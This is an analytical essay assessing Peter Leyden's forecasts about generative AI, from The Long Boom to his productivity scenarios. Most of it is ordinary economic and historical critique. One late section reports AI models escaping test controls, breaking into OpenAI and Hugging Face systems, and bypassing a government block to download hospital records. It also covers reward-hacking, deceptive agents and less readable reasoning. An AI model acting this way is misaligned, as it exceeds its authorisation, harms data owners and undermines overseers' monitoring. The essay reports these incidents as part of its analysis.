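# Peter Leyden's essays on generative AI as a general-purpose technology

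## Who is Peter Leyden, and what has he written about generative AI?

Peter Leyden is an American journalist, author and speaker who has written about technology and the future since the 1990s. He was managing editor of WIRED, a magazine that covered the early internet. In its 1997 cover story *The Long Boom*, he and the futurist Peter Schwartz imagined decades of peace and growth driven by computers and open markets. Since 2023 he has published two series of essays on the newsletter platform Substack about generative AI. Generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, learn patterns from large amounts of data and produce text, code, images or other content. Leyden puts generative AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, and he thinks that together with clean energy and bioengineering it could bring broad prosperity by 2050. HarperCollins plans to publish his book on the subject in 2027.

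Leyden started as a newspaper reporter in Birmingham, Alabama, and then covered Asia from Seoul, mostly for Newsweek. He left WIRED in 1998 to turn *The Long Boom* into a book, according to *Writing on The Great Progression & Much More*, a page on the site of Reinvent Futures, the foresight company he now runs. He later worked at Global Business Network, Schwartz's scenario-planning firm, and from 2005 to 2008 he taught Democrats in Washington to use the internet. His background is in journalism and forecasting, not engineering or economics. He writes in *A dozen reasons to read Peter Leyden at this critical juncture* that he learned about AI over many years around Silicon Valley, and then from the events he hosted after ChatGPT appeared. In the same essay he offers *The Long Boom* as proof of his foresight and says he wants to do for AI what it did for the digital age.

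### The Long Boom and its record

The article ran in July 1997, and a copy survives on the mailing list nettime. Leyden and Schwartz wrote it as a history of the 40 years since 1980, looking back from about 2020. In their account, growth comes from five waves of technology: personal computers, telecommunications, biotechnology, nanotechnology and alternative energy. New technology raises productivity in the rich countries, free trade spreads the growth to the rest of the world, and the resulting wealth eases political tensions. In this scenario, the US economy grows at about 4 percent a year from around 2000, and world growth reaches 6 percent by 2005, fast enough to double the world economy in 12 years.

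They also offered an explanation for why the billions companies had spent on computers had barely shown up in the productivity statistics. Citing the economist Paul Romer, they argued that people need about a generation to learn to use a fundamentally new technology well, so the payoff from the personal computer was just about to arrive. The book, which Leyden and Schwartz wrote with the entrepreneur Joel Hyatt, remained optimistic about growth. Knowledge at Wharton's *Mapping Out the Next 20 Year Boom* quotes them on sustainable growth rates of between 4 and 6 percent.

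Much of the computing forecast held up. Leyden and Schwartz expected the internet to become the main medium of the century, shopping to move online and video calls to catch on. They were too cautious in places. They expected Intel to build a chip with a billion transistors around 2010, but Will Dunn (2022) points out in *The end of the Long Boom* that Intel did it in 2005. They were wrong that quantum computers would take over from ordinary chips around 2015. Outside computing they did much worse. In their story, doctors have a perfected gene therapy for cancer around 2012, most new cars run on hydrogen by 2020, and four astronauts land on Mars that year. Russia settles down as a market economy in about 2005, and China is on a path toward more democratic politics by 2010. The oil market collapses by 2008, but Dunn notes that the price of oil hit a record high that year.

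Leyden says the story "mostly did" come true. He gave his evidence in a 2022 magazine article, which David Karpf's *The Curse of the Long Boom* quotes at length. Internet users went from 25 million to 4 billion. Apple went from near-bankruptcy to being the first trillion-dollar company. China's economy grew from under $1 trillion to $15 trillion, and 800 million people there left extreme poverty. The Dow Jones index rose from 5,000 to 30,000. Leyden concedes that he and Schwartz expected more progress on climate change and an earlier trip to Mars.

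These are large changes, and the rise of China and the internet were central to the 1997 article. But nothing on the list shows whether new technology lifted productivity and growth in the rich countries, which was the article's main economic claim. The Dow comes closest, but it is weak evidence. Dunn attributes the long bull market after 2009 to central banks, which made borrowing very cheap and created more than $10 trillion in new money. Over the same years, productivity growth in Britain fell and real wages stagnated. Dunn writes mainly about Britain, so this doesn't settle the matter for the United States, but productivity is the right measure and Leyden leaves it out of his scorecard.

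Then there are the "scenario spoilers", a sidebar of ten things that could cut the boom short. Jason Kottke, in *Revisiting the Long Boom*, reprints the list:

- a new cold war between the US and China
- new technologies that fail to raise productivity
- a Russia that turns into a kleptocracy or a nationalist threat
- a breakdown of European integration
- climate change that disrupts the food supply
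- a rise in crime and terrorism
- a surge in cancer from pollution
- soaring energy prices
- an uncontrollable plague
- a social and cultural backlash against progress

Kottke counts seven of these as having happened. He is generous with some of them, since the plague on the list was to kill more than 200 million people and COVID-19 killed far fewer. Leyden goes further in the passage Karpf quotes, saying that all ten appeared in some form but still did not stop the larger story. This is an odd defense, because if everything that could end the boom can happen and the boom still counts as having happened, it is hard to think of anything that would have counted against it.

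Karpf, who assigns the article every semester in a course on the history of the digital future, makes much the same complaint, that a forecaster who reworks old predictions until they look right learns nothing from them. He thinks the technologies in the article were plausible enough, but that Leyden and Schwartz misjudged how people would behave because they assumed that the gains would spread widely and that nobody would use the new tools to do harm.

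Leyden can reply that *The Long Boom* was never a prediction. He and Schwartz called it a scenario, "both positive and plausible", and they had a decent reason for writing one, since in 1997 it was much harder to picture the world going well than going badly. Karpf calls such scenarios predictions with built-in deniability. That seems too harsh for the original article, which is open about what might go wrong. The criticism better fits Leyden's later use of the article, because he now cites what it got right as proof of foresight and so should also account for what it got wrong.

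### Between the two booms

Leyden went back to long-range forecasting on the online publishing platform Medium. In 2017 he wrote a four-part series on California as a preview of American politics. *The Transformation* followed in 2020, a six-part series in which a member of Generation Z looks back from 2100 on how the country solved climate change, inequality and polarization. In 2022 the online magazine Big Think published his 10,000-word article *The Great Progression*, two months before ChatGPT's release. It forecast simultaneous booms in energy, biotechnology and computing between 2025 and 2050, which Leyden called a "Long Boom Squared", and included ten new spoilers.

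The article also contained a political forecast that soon proved wrong. Karpf reports that Leyden declared the era of Reagan and Trump over as of 2020, with a progressive era to follow. By March 2025, in *What is The Great Progression*, Leyden was describing a second Trump administration that was dismantling the postwar state. He kept his story unchanged and treated this as the breakdown of old systems that comes before the building of new ones. He may be right about that, but it is not what he forecast in 2022.

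### The first series: essays from a room in San Francisco

Since 2023, Leyden has called generative AI a "general-purpose technology". Economists took the term from a 1995 paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who used it for technologies such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. They gave such a technology three traits: it spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving for a long time, and makes further invention easier in the industries that adopt it, so that advances in the technology and in its uses reinforce each other. Leyden uses the term more freely, applying it in his 2025 launch essay to AI, clean energy and bioengineering without setting out any tests.

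The first series, which he eventually named *The AI Age Begins*, grew out of six events in 2023 and 2024 at Shack15, a private club in San Francisco's Ferry Building. Each event had a single question, about 250 invited guests (Reinvent Futures gives the number as 300 on its website) and around a dozen speakers with five minutes each. Leyden chose the question, hosted the evening and then wrote an essay on what he thought the participants had learned. At the first event, on 24 May 2023, the question was how big a deal generative AI was. In June it was what good the technology could do, which Leyden wrote about in *The Many, Many Positive Possibilities of Generative AI*, and in July it was what could go wrong.

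Autodesk, Capgemini and Slalom sponsored the first event, and the law firm White & Case had joined them by July. Two of the July speakers who argued for light regulation came from organizations that helped put on the event: Earl Comstock was senior policy counsel at White & Case, and C.C. Gong had cofounded Cerebral Valley, a community of AI founders and a partner in the events. Leyden names the sponsors and gives the speakers' affiliations in *The Actual Risks of Generative AI*, and there is no sign that a sponsor told anyone what to say.

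The July event ended with a show of hands on which of a dozen risks mattered most. Leyden gives what he calls his "quick subjective analysis" of the result. He uses hardly any numbers ("more than half the people in the room" is among the most exact) and mixes the room's opinions with his own, though he says where they differ. For example, the audience did not put job losses at the top, but he thought they would be felt first.

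Essays made this way mostly record what well-informed enthusiasts in San Francisco believed at the time, which is worth having. Some of the testimony is more informative because it comes from a skeptic who changed his mind. In *The Real Implications of Generative AI*, Leyden quotes the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg, a self-described skeptic about AI for 50 years, who now thought that machines could be creative. Leyden also printed dissent from the entrepreneur Sunil Paul, who warned the same audience against assuming that all technologies speed up or that one breakthrough brings on the next, citing the speed of airliners and the lunar cities that never followed the Moon landing. Reinvent Futures' *Convening His Extraordinary Network as The AI Age Begins* acknowledges that most guests at the 2024 climate event thought AI would help but would not make up for setbacks elsewhere.

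We can't learn from the essays how much AI raises output or how quickly ordinary firms will adopt it, because nobody at Leyden's events was measuring either. The guests also weren't a fair sample of expert opinion, since Leyden invited them from his own networks, in the city with the most at stake in AI's success. Brad Stone of Bloomberg wrote that the first night "had the feel of a religious revival," in a report reproduced in Reinvent Futures' *Our 2023 Season*.

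### The second series and the book

In March 2025 Leyden relaunched the newsletter as *The Great Progression: 2025 to 2050*. In these essays he makes his own arguments, with more history and politics and far less reporting from events than before. He replaced the corporate sponsors with paying subscribers, saying that he needed to be free to write what he thought. He wrote in the launch essay that he would concentrate on AI's positive potential because plenty of people already work on its risks.

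The table lists the essays that deal most directly with AI. The dates for the second series come from the index on Leyden's Substack, and the order of the first series comes from Reinvent Futures' *The AI Age Begins series in Substack*.

| Date | Essay | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | *The Great Progression Begins* | Introduction to the first series |
| 2023 (event in May) | *The Real Implications of Generative AI* | How big a change it is |
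| 2023 (event in June) | *The Many, Many Positive Possibilities of Generative AI* | What good it could do |
| 2023 (event in July) | *The Actual Risks of Generative AI* | Which dangers deserve attention |
| 2024 | *The Case for Techno-Optimism Around AI* | Reasons for hope |
| 2024 | *How AI Could Supercharge Progress in Solving Climate Change* | AI and clean energy |
| 2024 | *AI Will Help Bring About the Bio Age Too* | AI and bioengineering |
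| March 2025 | *What is The Great Progression: 2025 to 2050?* | Introduction to the second series |
| 6 May 2025 | *AI May Bring Civilizational-scale Change & The New Enlightenment* | A parallel with 18th-century Europe |
| 17 June 2025 | *The New Mantra* | Redesigning whole fields from scratch around AI |
| 5 August 2025 | *The Next Great American Mission* | An AI-powered society that works for everyone |
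| 17 March 2026 | *AI Could Trigger the Biggest Productivity Boom Ever* | Productivity, growth and wages |
| 12 May 2026 | *The World of 2050* | How much better life could get in 25 years |

Freethink and its sister site Big Think republished the second series, often under new titles. Freethink's *Peter Leyden* page, for example, lists *The New Mantra* as "What if you could start civilization over with AI?" Leyden seems to have stopped publishing the essays on Medium, since Reinvent Futures links there only for the 2017 and 2020 series and to Substack for both AI series. The May 2026 essay was the twentieth and last under the Big Think contract. A month later, in *The Great Progression Series is Going to Reboot*, Leyden paused the newsletter, which had more than 17,000 subscribers, and promised to return in the fall with essays on strategy. In late November the index still ended with the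 May essay.

The book's publication date has slipped a little. HarperCollins approached Leyden in the spring of 2025 after reading the early essays, and they finalized a contract that July, with publication set for January 2027, according to Leyden's web page for *The Great Progression*. In June 2026 he said only that it would come out in the "opening months of 2027". A bookseller now lists Leyden's *The Great Progression* (2027) as a Harper hardcover for 6 April 2027, with the subtitle *How a Tech-Positive Majority Will Reinvent America and Build a World of Abundance*.

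## Does the comparison with electricity and the internet hold?

Leyden compares AI with earlier technologies for two reasons. He wants to show how much it will change, and he wants to show that its dangers are no reason to stop. He makes the second point in *The Actual Risks of Generative AI*, his 2023 essay, where Leyden imagines a tribe arguing over its first campfire. One person likes the cooked meat and the warmth. Another has burned a hand, worries about the thatch hut and wants to douse the flames. The worrier loses the vote. Leyden replays the scene for electricity, whose critic fears for the workers stringing up power lines and for a child with a fork, and then for the internet, whose critics warn of porn, crime and false information. In steps, the argument is:

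1. Fire, electricity and the internet each brought real dangers.
2. Their benefits were far larger than the dangers.
3. The dangers "can be, and always have been, mitigated over time".
4. AI is the next general-purpose technology.
5. So people can manage AI's risks too, and should keep developing it while they do.

Leyden doesn't claim that AI is harmless, and he says that people must act responsibly. The first two steps are also hard to dispute, since hardly anyone would give up electricity to avoid electric shocks. The internet is a weaker example. Leyden counts it as a success, but he says people are still fine-tuning their answers to its downsides. Later in the essay, he describes two of the AI risks on his list, misinformation and the threat to democracy, as amplified versions of social media problems that societies are still trying to solve.

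### The steam engine and the new Enlightenment

Leyden made a larger claim in a May 2025 essay that Freethink republished as *How AI could usher in The New Enlightenment*. He thinks AI is underhyped and could change civilization as much as the steam engine did. The steam engine freed people from the limits of human and animal muscle, and he argues that AI does the same for mental work, which until now needed a biological brain. He pairs each of six "mega-inventions" of the Enlightenment, which he dates from 1680 to 1800, with a successor between 1980 and 2100.

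| Enlightenment invention | Successor | Leyden's complaint about the original |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical engines | Artificial intelligence | None |
| Carbon energy | Clean energy | Climate change |
| Industrial production | Bioengineering | Pollution and waste |
| Financial capitalism | "Sustainable" capitalism | A small elite with great wealth and power |
| Representative democracy | Digital democracy | A design that needs an overhaul |
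| Nation states | Global governance | Poor cooperation on planetary problems |

Leyden divides the Enlightenment into three 40-year stages, with new technology first, then a new economy, then new politics. He sees the same order today and dates the technology stage from 1980 to 2020.

Leyden's dates are too neat. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 mostly pumped water out of mines, and steam drove few factories until James Watt's improved engines of the 1770s and 1780s, well into what Leyden treats as the political stage. He also admits that the last three successors are speculative, so half of the parallel is a forecast. The comparison between muscle power and brain power is better than the timeline, but it fits poorly with the campfire story. The right-hand column of the table is Leyden's own account of how earlier breakthroughs turned out, and he writes that many of them now cause more problems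 than they solve.

### Is AI a general-purpose technology?

AI in late 2026 does well on Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's three traits: wide use, long improvement and a boost to further invention.

Improvement is the easiest to show. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) sees a lot of evidence that AI is already speeding up progress in AI. His first example is what METR, an independent evaluation organization, concluded about Anthropic's rate of progress after spending three months inside the AI company.

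AI's effect on invention also goes beyond Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's 1995 definition. They had in mind a factory owner who redesigns a plant around electric motors. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but the engineers did the thinking. If AI takes over much of that thinking, the technology can improve at a pace that no longer depends on how many good engineers there are.

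Wide use is less settled. Lawyers, programmers and writers use generative AI, but many don't find that it transforms their work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) responds to a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel concedes that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

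Even so, calling AI a general-purpose technology seems fair. But that isn't enough to establish Leyden's conclusion, because the three traits are economic, and a technology could have all of them and still do irreparable harm. His reassurance has to depend on the third step of his argument, the claim about mitigation.

### Have people always mitigated the dangers?

The historical record is very weak evidence about dangers that could wipe out humanity, because only survivors can look back on it. If a technology had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, anyone around afterward to write its history would report that people had handled the danger, and they would report the same if the chance had been one in a million. The record is decent evidence about smaller dangers, such as burns, shocks and online fraud, because the victims and their neighbors lived to learn from them.

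Mitigation has also tended to come late. In *How Bioengineering Will Help Save the Planet*, Leyden calls the early side effects of industrial production "horrific". He says regulation and better technology have brought the worst of them under control only in the last 50 years or so, roughly 250 years after Newcomen's engine, and only in developed economies. By his figures, the world still releases about 80 percent of its wastewater untreated, and air pollution still causes millions of premature deaths. This does count as mitigation "over time", but several generations lived with the damage first.

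In Leyden's *The World of 2050*, a narrator looking back from mid-century says AI spread unusually fast because, unlike electricity and the internet, it didn't need decades of new infrastructure. If that's right, people may have much less time to learn how to make AI safer, and the slow learning that eventually made older technologies safer is a poor model for it.

Leyden's account of climate change conflicts with his claim in the 2023 essay that people soon figured out how to deal with all the risks of fire. In 2025 he described wood as the first carbon fuel, followed by coal, oil, gas and a warming planet, which implies that people are still dealing with those risks. Even in his hopeful story of 2050, the world has only "turned the corner" on warming and hasn't solved it.

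Leyden has a good reply to this. He argues that the modern world would be less prosperous without carbon energy, that it was probably the only way to power civilization at that stage, and that people didn't fully understand its effect on the climate until the last few decades. Refusing coal in 1750 would have meant giving up most of what followed, including the wealth and science that now make clean energy possible, and few people would accept that.

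This is a strong argument against banning a technology, which is what the critics in his campfire story want, but a much weaker one against going more slowly or adding safeguards earlier. A country could have burned coal and still cleaned up its smoke a century sooner. AI developers also cannot claim later that they did not know the dangers, because people are describing them now, including at Leyden's own events.

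Leyden credits building codes, safety inspections and plastic socket covers with making electricity safe. For AI, though, he wants the national government to protect the people developing its positive uses from liability. His model is the light regulation of the early internet, including Section 230, the 1996 law that shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. The history of electricity supports imposing duties on builders, as codes and inspections do, rather than removing one, as a liability shield does. The only reason he gives for preferring a lighter approach for AI is the innovation it allowed on the internet.

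### What the speakers disagreed about in 2023

The experts at the July 2023 event disagreed more than Leyden's conclusion suggests. Jerry Kaplan, who cofounded one of the first AI companies in 1981, was the most dismissive of runaway AI. In the longer quotations that Leyden published separately, Kaplan calls fear of superintelligence "complete nonsense". He says these systems have no desires or intentions, so they will never be interested in taking over. But he also says that generative AI already is artificial general intelligence or is about to be, and that it might be the most important invention ever because it is a tool that can use other tools.

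De Kai, an AI professor and a pioneer of machine translation, was more afraid of people. He worried about two problems that make each other worse. Chatbots answer so fluently that people believe them too readily, and what the answers leave out can deepen fear and polarization. AI is also bringing terrible weapons, such as fleets of 3D-printed drones that could carry engineered pathogens, within reach of angry individuals. He thought humanity had survived weapons of mass destruction only because a handful of states had them. Leyden's argument leaves out this example, in which people managed a danger by keeping the technology scarce.

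Brian Behlendorf, then chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, said AI was comparable to other information technology, not to nuclear or biological weapons, and that the right response to its harms was to "equalize access". Open models would let outsiders see how the systems work and let defenders use AI against AI-enabled harm.

Whether De Kai or Behlendorf is right depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same tool. Wide access works well if defenders can fix software about as fast as attackers can break into it, but it works badly for an engineered virus, where one person can start an outbreak and everyone else needs protection. R "Ray" Wang, a technology analyst who also spoke, was pessimistic even about software, saying of the AI-assisted attacks during the pandemic that "everybody had a good offense, nobody had a good defense". Leyden says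 he shares De Kai's concern and presents open source as a possible solution, but he doesn't explain how to reconcile the two.

In a show of hands, the audience put security attacks, misinformation and the kind of extinction risk De Kai described near the top of their worries. Relatively few people worried about AI overlords. They had just heard De Kai speak, so the vote reflects the mood in the room more than the actual risks.

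### Leyden's ranking, three years on

Leyden gave his own ranking alongside the vote. He thought hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) would "largely get solved" in the next few years, and so would bias. He thought privacy and copyright would need new government rules through the 2020s. He expected job losses and inequality to hurt first, and he expected governments and the military to work early on security and on extinction through misuse. He put AI overlords last, saying there would be "decades" to deal with them and no need to "waste many brain cells" on them now.

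The forecast about hallucinations is hard to judge because Leyden didn't say what "largely" meant. Models are much more accurate than they were in 2023 but still make things up. The remaining errors may also do harm out of proportion to their number, because people will check the output less as it improves. Dazza Greenwood, who worked on AI in law at MIT, warned at the same event that the tools were "seductively good" and tempted tired people to paste in work they hadn't checked.

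Leyden expected fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to fix these flaws. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. Ethan Shaotran, a Harvard student who spoke in July, compared it to parents rewarding a child. Reinforcement learning has made models much more capable, but it can also teach them to cheat. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on how this might happen: if the scoring program doesn't detect that a model cheated, it rewards the cheating, and the model cheats more often. Reinforcement learning may therefore have added a flaw that Leyden didn't list.

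Leyden's prediction about copyright runs to the end of the decade. In the United States, the copyright fight has so far taken place mainly in the courts. Earl Comstock, a lawyer at White & Case, told the July audience that judges would probably apply old law to new harms. Leyden thought this was "a very bad way" to set terms for a new technology.

Leyden was right that security would matter early. AI companies now test how well their models can hack, because they expect criminals and hostile states to use them. In 2026, one of those tests went wrong in a way that no speaker on his stage had described.

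### Can old technologies guide us on systems that act alone?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models. The models got around the controls that kept them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and says AI agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". In September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports of troubling behavior. By mid-October, Forlini had counted 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosure page. In one, a government website blocked a model's request for hospital data. The model got past the block and downloaded 24 years of records, after writing in its notes that this might not be ethical.

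Kaplan could fairly say that none of this requires a wish to take over. As far as anyone can tell, the models were trying to finish their assigned tasks. But he concluded too quickly that a system without desires poses no danger. A system can do serious damage without wanting anything in the human sense if it pursues a task hard enough and can use other tools.

The older technologies aren't much help in planning for AI safety, because an AI agent that meets a barrier may search for a way around it, and a more capable agent will find more ways. Insulating a wire deals with its hazard, and building codes work because the hazard stays the same after the inspector leaves. Safety engineers working on AI have to plan for a hazard that reacts to their precautions.

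Some evidence still supports Leyden. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a running catalog of cases, includes 25 in which an agent both overstepped its task and tried to deceive. None of these agents effectively disabled its monitors or erased its traces, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. OpenAI has since tightened its security, cut models off from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring. People have been harmed, mildly so far, and have changed what they do, which is the pattern Leyden describes.

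But monitoring only helps if someone does it and the models' reasoning stays readable. OpenAI learned of or disclosed most of the 19 incidents months after they happened. It also found that the written reasoning of its newer GPT-6 Astra model reveals substantially less about possible misbehavior, according to Fortune (2026). Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told the magazine that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't cover incidents like these. Much of what the public knows about them comes from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures, whereas electrical safety did not depend on voluntary efforts.

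### Superintelligence before 2050

In March 2026, Leyden gave his "decades" a firmer date in *AI Could Trigger the Biggest Productivity Boom Ever*. Some experts expect AI to become superintelligent, meaning far better than the best human experts in almost every field, and to free itself from human control. Leyden writes that he doesn't believe this will happen between 2025 and 2050. He reasons that productivity gains take time because people have to adopt new technologies and adapt to them.

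This is a good reason to doubt a sudden leap in economic output, which is the essay's main subject. An AI that could run a hospital adds nothing to output until a hospital adopts it. But slow adoption by hospitals doesn't prevent a laboratory from building such an AI. The model behind most of the July break-in was used only inside OpenAI, so it did its damage before any customer had adopted it. AI research may also be the field that adopts AI fastest, since the companies that make the models can use them first.

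Patel builds his forecast on that last point. He thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and possibly within months. Automated research would then produce so much progress in a single year that by 2030 AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. He also accepts that today's models are worse at real jobs than their test scores suggest, so slow adoption and fast progress can go together. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away, and such a large change in three months is some reason to be careful with the new date too.

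In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is still ten years before the end of the period Leyden calls the Great Progression.

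These forecasts don't directly contradict Leyden, because they concern what AI will be able to do, and he was talking about a superintelligence that escapes control. He could accept Patel's date and still expect people to stay in charge, but he would have to explain how, and the speed at which businesses adopt AI has little to do with that. His 2023 advice to leave the question of control for decades looks weaker, because even Erdil sees a one-in-five chance of AI beyond any human expert before 2029, which is reason to think about control now.

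## How large a productivity gain does he expect, and do his figures work?

Leyden expects AI to add a lot to the economy, though he thinks the gain will be limited by the time people take to adopt it. In his March 2026 essay on productivity, he works out what would happen if US productivity grew for 25 years at 2.5 percent a year, or at 4 percent, which he calls twice the rate of the postwar boom. He doesn't commit to either number, though the narrator of *The World of 2050* looks back on faster growth than in the postwar years. His compounding is correct, but he confuses two measures of productivity, which makes a very large difference at 4 percent.

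### Estimates from people who use AI

In 2023 Leyden had only testimony as evidence. At the June event Anton Troynikov, founder of the AI startup Chroma, estimated that the new tools had multiplied his productivity as a programmer by two to five. Leyden said he had heard similar estimates from other skilled coders. The economic historian Brad DeLong then predicted that knowledge workers, whom he put at 20 percent of the American workforce, would "come close to doubling what they can do individually."

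By March 2026 Leyden could cite his own experience as evidence. He had loaded 18 months of transcribed voice notes and every passage he had highlighted on his Kindle into NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about a user's own documents. The tool could find the six passages most relevant to a topic in 30 seconds. He estimated that he was two to three times as productive as when he wrote his earlier books with human research assistants, and he expected to be ten times as productive within a year or two. He thought the whole economy was "highly unlikely" to gain that much.

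People are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterward believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

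Troynikov's estimate may also cover only part of his job. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *No, AI is not Making Engineers 10x as Productive*, gives the same range, two to five times, but only for typing code, which he calls a small portion of his work. If typing code takes a quarter of someone's week and AI makes it five times as fast, the whole job takes 20 percent less time, so output rises by 25 percent. Since Willison wrote that, AI agents have taken on more than typing, but people still have to decide what to build and check that it works.

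Writing books has the same problem, and Leyden also doesn't say whether he means more books or more value when he calls himself three times as productive. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, summarizes research by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, who found that the number of new books tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. Readers may still benefit because they have more good books to choose from, but three times as many books is not three times as much value.

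### What controlled studies find

Most studies that compare people working with and without AI find gains, but usually well short of a doubling. Imas reviews many of these studies. Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues analyzed three randomized trials with nearly 5,000 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Programmers with an AI assistant completed about 26 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program), although more of their attempts to build the software failed. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company phased in an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15 percent more issues per hour. Less experienced agents gained 30 to 35 percent, while the most skilled gained almost nothing.

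The best result comes from a Swedish trial of 105,934 women. Radiologists who used AI to help screen mammograms needed 44 percent fewer readings than the usual two per woman and found 29 percent more cancers. That nearly doubles output per reading, though reading mammograms is only part of a radiologist's job.

Other studies find no gain, or a loss. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 consultants tasks to do with or without GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants using it worked 25 percent faster and did better work. On a task beyond its abilities, they did 19 percentage points worse than consultants without it. In October 2026, *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* reported that an AI agent did not help robotics developers finish more tasks, work faster or build better solutions. The researchers thought inexperience with agents was a major cause, and the developers'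 AI-assisted code improved between the two test days.

One experiment suggests that the gains could reach well beyond DeLong's knowledge workers. In Gálvez and Lombardi's *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), 1,174 adults solved a business problem with or without an AI assistant. More and less educated people both did better with AI, but the less educated gained more, which narrowed the gap between them by about three-quarters.

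Good trials are also becoming harder to run. METR (2026), which had run the trial with 16 programmers, started a larger one in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers from the original trial were 18 percent faster with AI and new recruits were 4 percent faster, but the margin of error for both groups included no effect. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because 30 to 50 percent of the programmers held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One programmer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. So tenfold gains on particular tasks are believable, and the trial missed some of them. These studies are better evidence than Leyden's or Troynikov's guesses about their own gains, but most of them used models that are now well out of date, so they probably understate what current models can do.

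### The 25-year scenarios

Leyden's scenarios use total factor productivity, or TFP, which is output relative to all inputs combined, chiefly labor and capital. Labor productivity is output per hour worked. If a bakery buys a second oven and each baker makes more bread per hour, labor productivity rises. TFP rises only if the bakery makes more bread with the same bakers and ovens, perhaps by scheduling them better. Leyden explains the difference and chooses TFP because he considers it more important.

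Productivity that grows at an annual rate g for 25 years is multiplied by (1 + g)²⁵. At 4 percent that is 1.04²⁵, or 2.67, a gain of 167 percent. The first two columns of figures in the table are Leyden's. The last two convert his TFP rates into output per hour.

| Scenario | TFP growth per year | TFP gain in 25 years | Output per hour, growth per year | Output per hour, gain in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
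| Pace of 2007 to 2019 | 0.6% | 16% | 0.9% | 25% |
| Pace of 1995 to 2007 | 1.4% | 42% | 2.1% | 68% |
| Pace of 1948 to 1973 | 1.9% | 60% | 2.85% | 102% |
| AI, lower scenario | 2.5% | 85% | 3.75% | 151% |
| AI, higher scenario | 4% | 167% | 6% | about 330% |

His historical rates are close to the official ones. In FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series, the TFP index rises from 47.9 in 1948 to 76.3 in 1973, a gain of 59 percent, or 1.9 percent a year. For 1995 to 2007, the current data give 1.3 percent, slightly below his 1.4.

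His mistake is to say that "the average worker" could produce 60 percent more by 1973, when 60 percent was the gain in TFP. Output per worker grew faster than TFP because workers also had more and better machines by then. Growth in output per hour is roughly TFP growth plus capital's share of income times the growth in capital per hour. If capital's share is one-third, a common assumption, and businesses invest enough for capital to grow as fast as output, TFP accounts for two-thirds of the growth in output per hour. Multiplying Leyden's rates by 1.5 therefore gives the figures in the table.

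The postwar record fits this well. Output per hour outside farming doubled between 1948 and 1973, growing 2.9 percent a year, from 37.7 to 76.6 in the official table *Productivity and related data, business and nonfarm business sectors, 1947-2000*. For 1960 to 1973, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions to labor productivity growth* attributes 2.0 points of the 3.0 percent annual growth to TFP, 0.9 to capital and 0.1 to changes in the makeup of the workforce.

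Leyden also understates recent productivity growth. He says that at the pace of 2007 to 2019, the average worker would produce only 16 percent more after 25 years. But output per hour grew by 1.5 percent a year in that period, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity, output, and inputs*, which would amount to a gain of 45 percent over 25 years.

### What he probably meant by 4 percent

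Leyden adds labor force growth of 0.5 percent a year to his 4 percent productivity growth and gets GDP growth of 4.5 percent. The sum is correct only if the 4 percent is growth in output per worker. If it were growth in total factor productivity, GDP would grow by about 6.5 percent a year.

The simplest correction is to treat his two AI scenarios as labor productivity growth and ignore his label for them. His GDP figure then works, but his comparison with the postwar boom is still wrong. Output per hour grew by 2.9 percent a year during the boom, so his higher scenario of 4 percent would be about 1.4 times as fast, not twice as fast. His lower scenario of 2.5 percent would be slower than the boom, although he says it would be faster.

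Leyden defends 4 percent by pointing out that China has managed it, as did Europe and Japan while rebuilding after World War II. Those economies could grow quickly by copying machines and methods that richer countries already used, while the United States would have to invent most of its own.

He also says that a company paying a worker $100,000 in 2025 could afford to pay the equivalent of $267,000 in 2050. That assumes workers keep the same share of what they produce. From 1948 to 1973, output per hour and real hourly pay both doubled. From 1973 to 2000, output per hour rose by 54 percent but real hourly pay rose by only 27 percent. Going by the unit costs and prices in the same table, about a third of that gap came from a fall in labor's share. The rest arose because consumer prices rose faster than the prices of what businesses produced.

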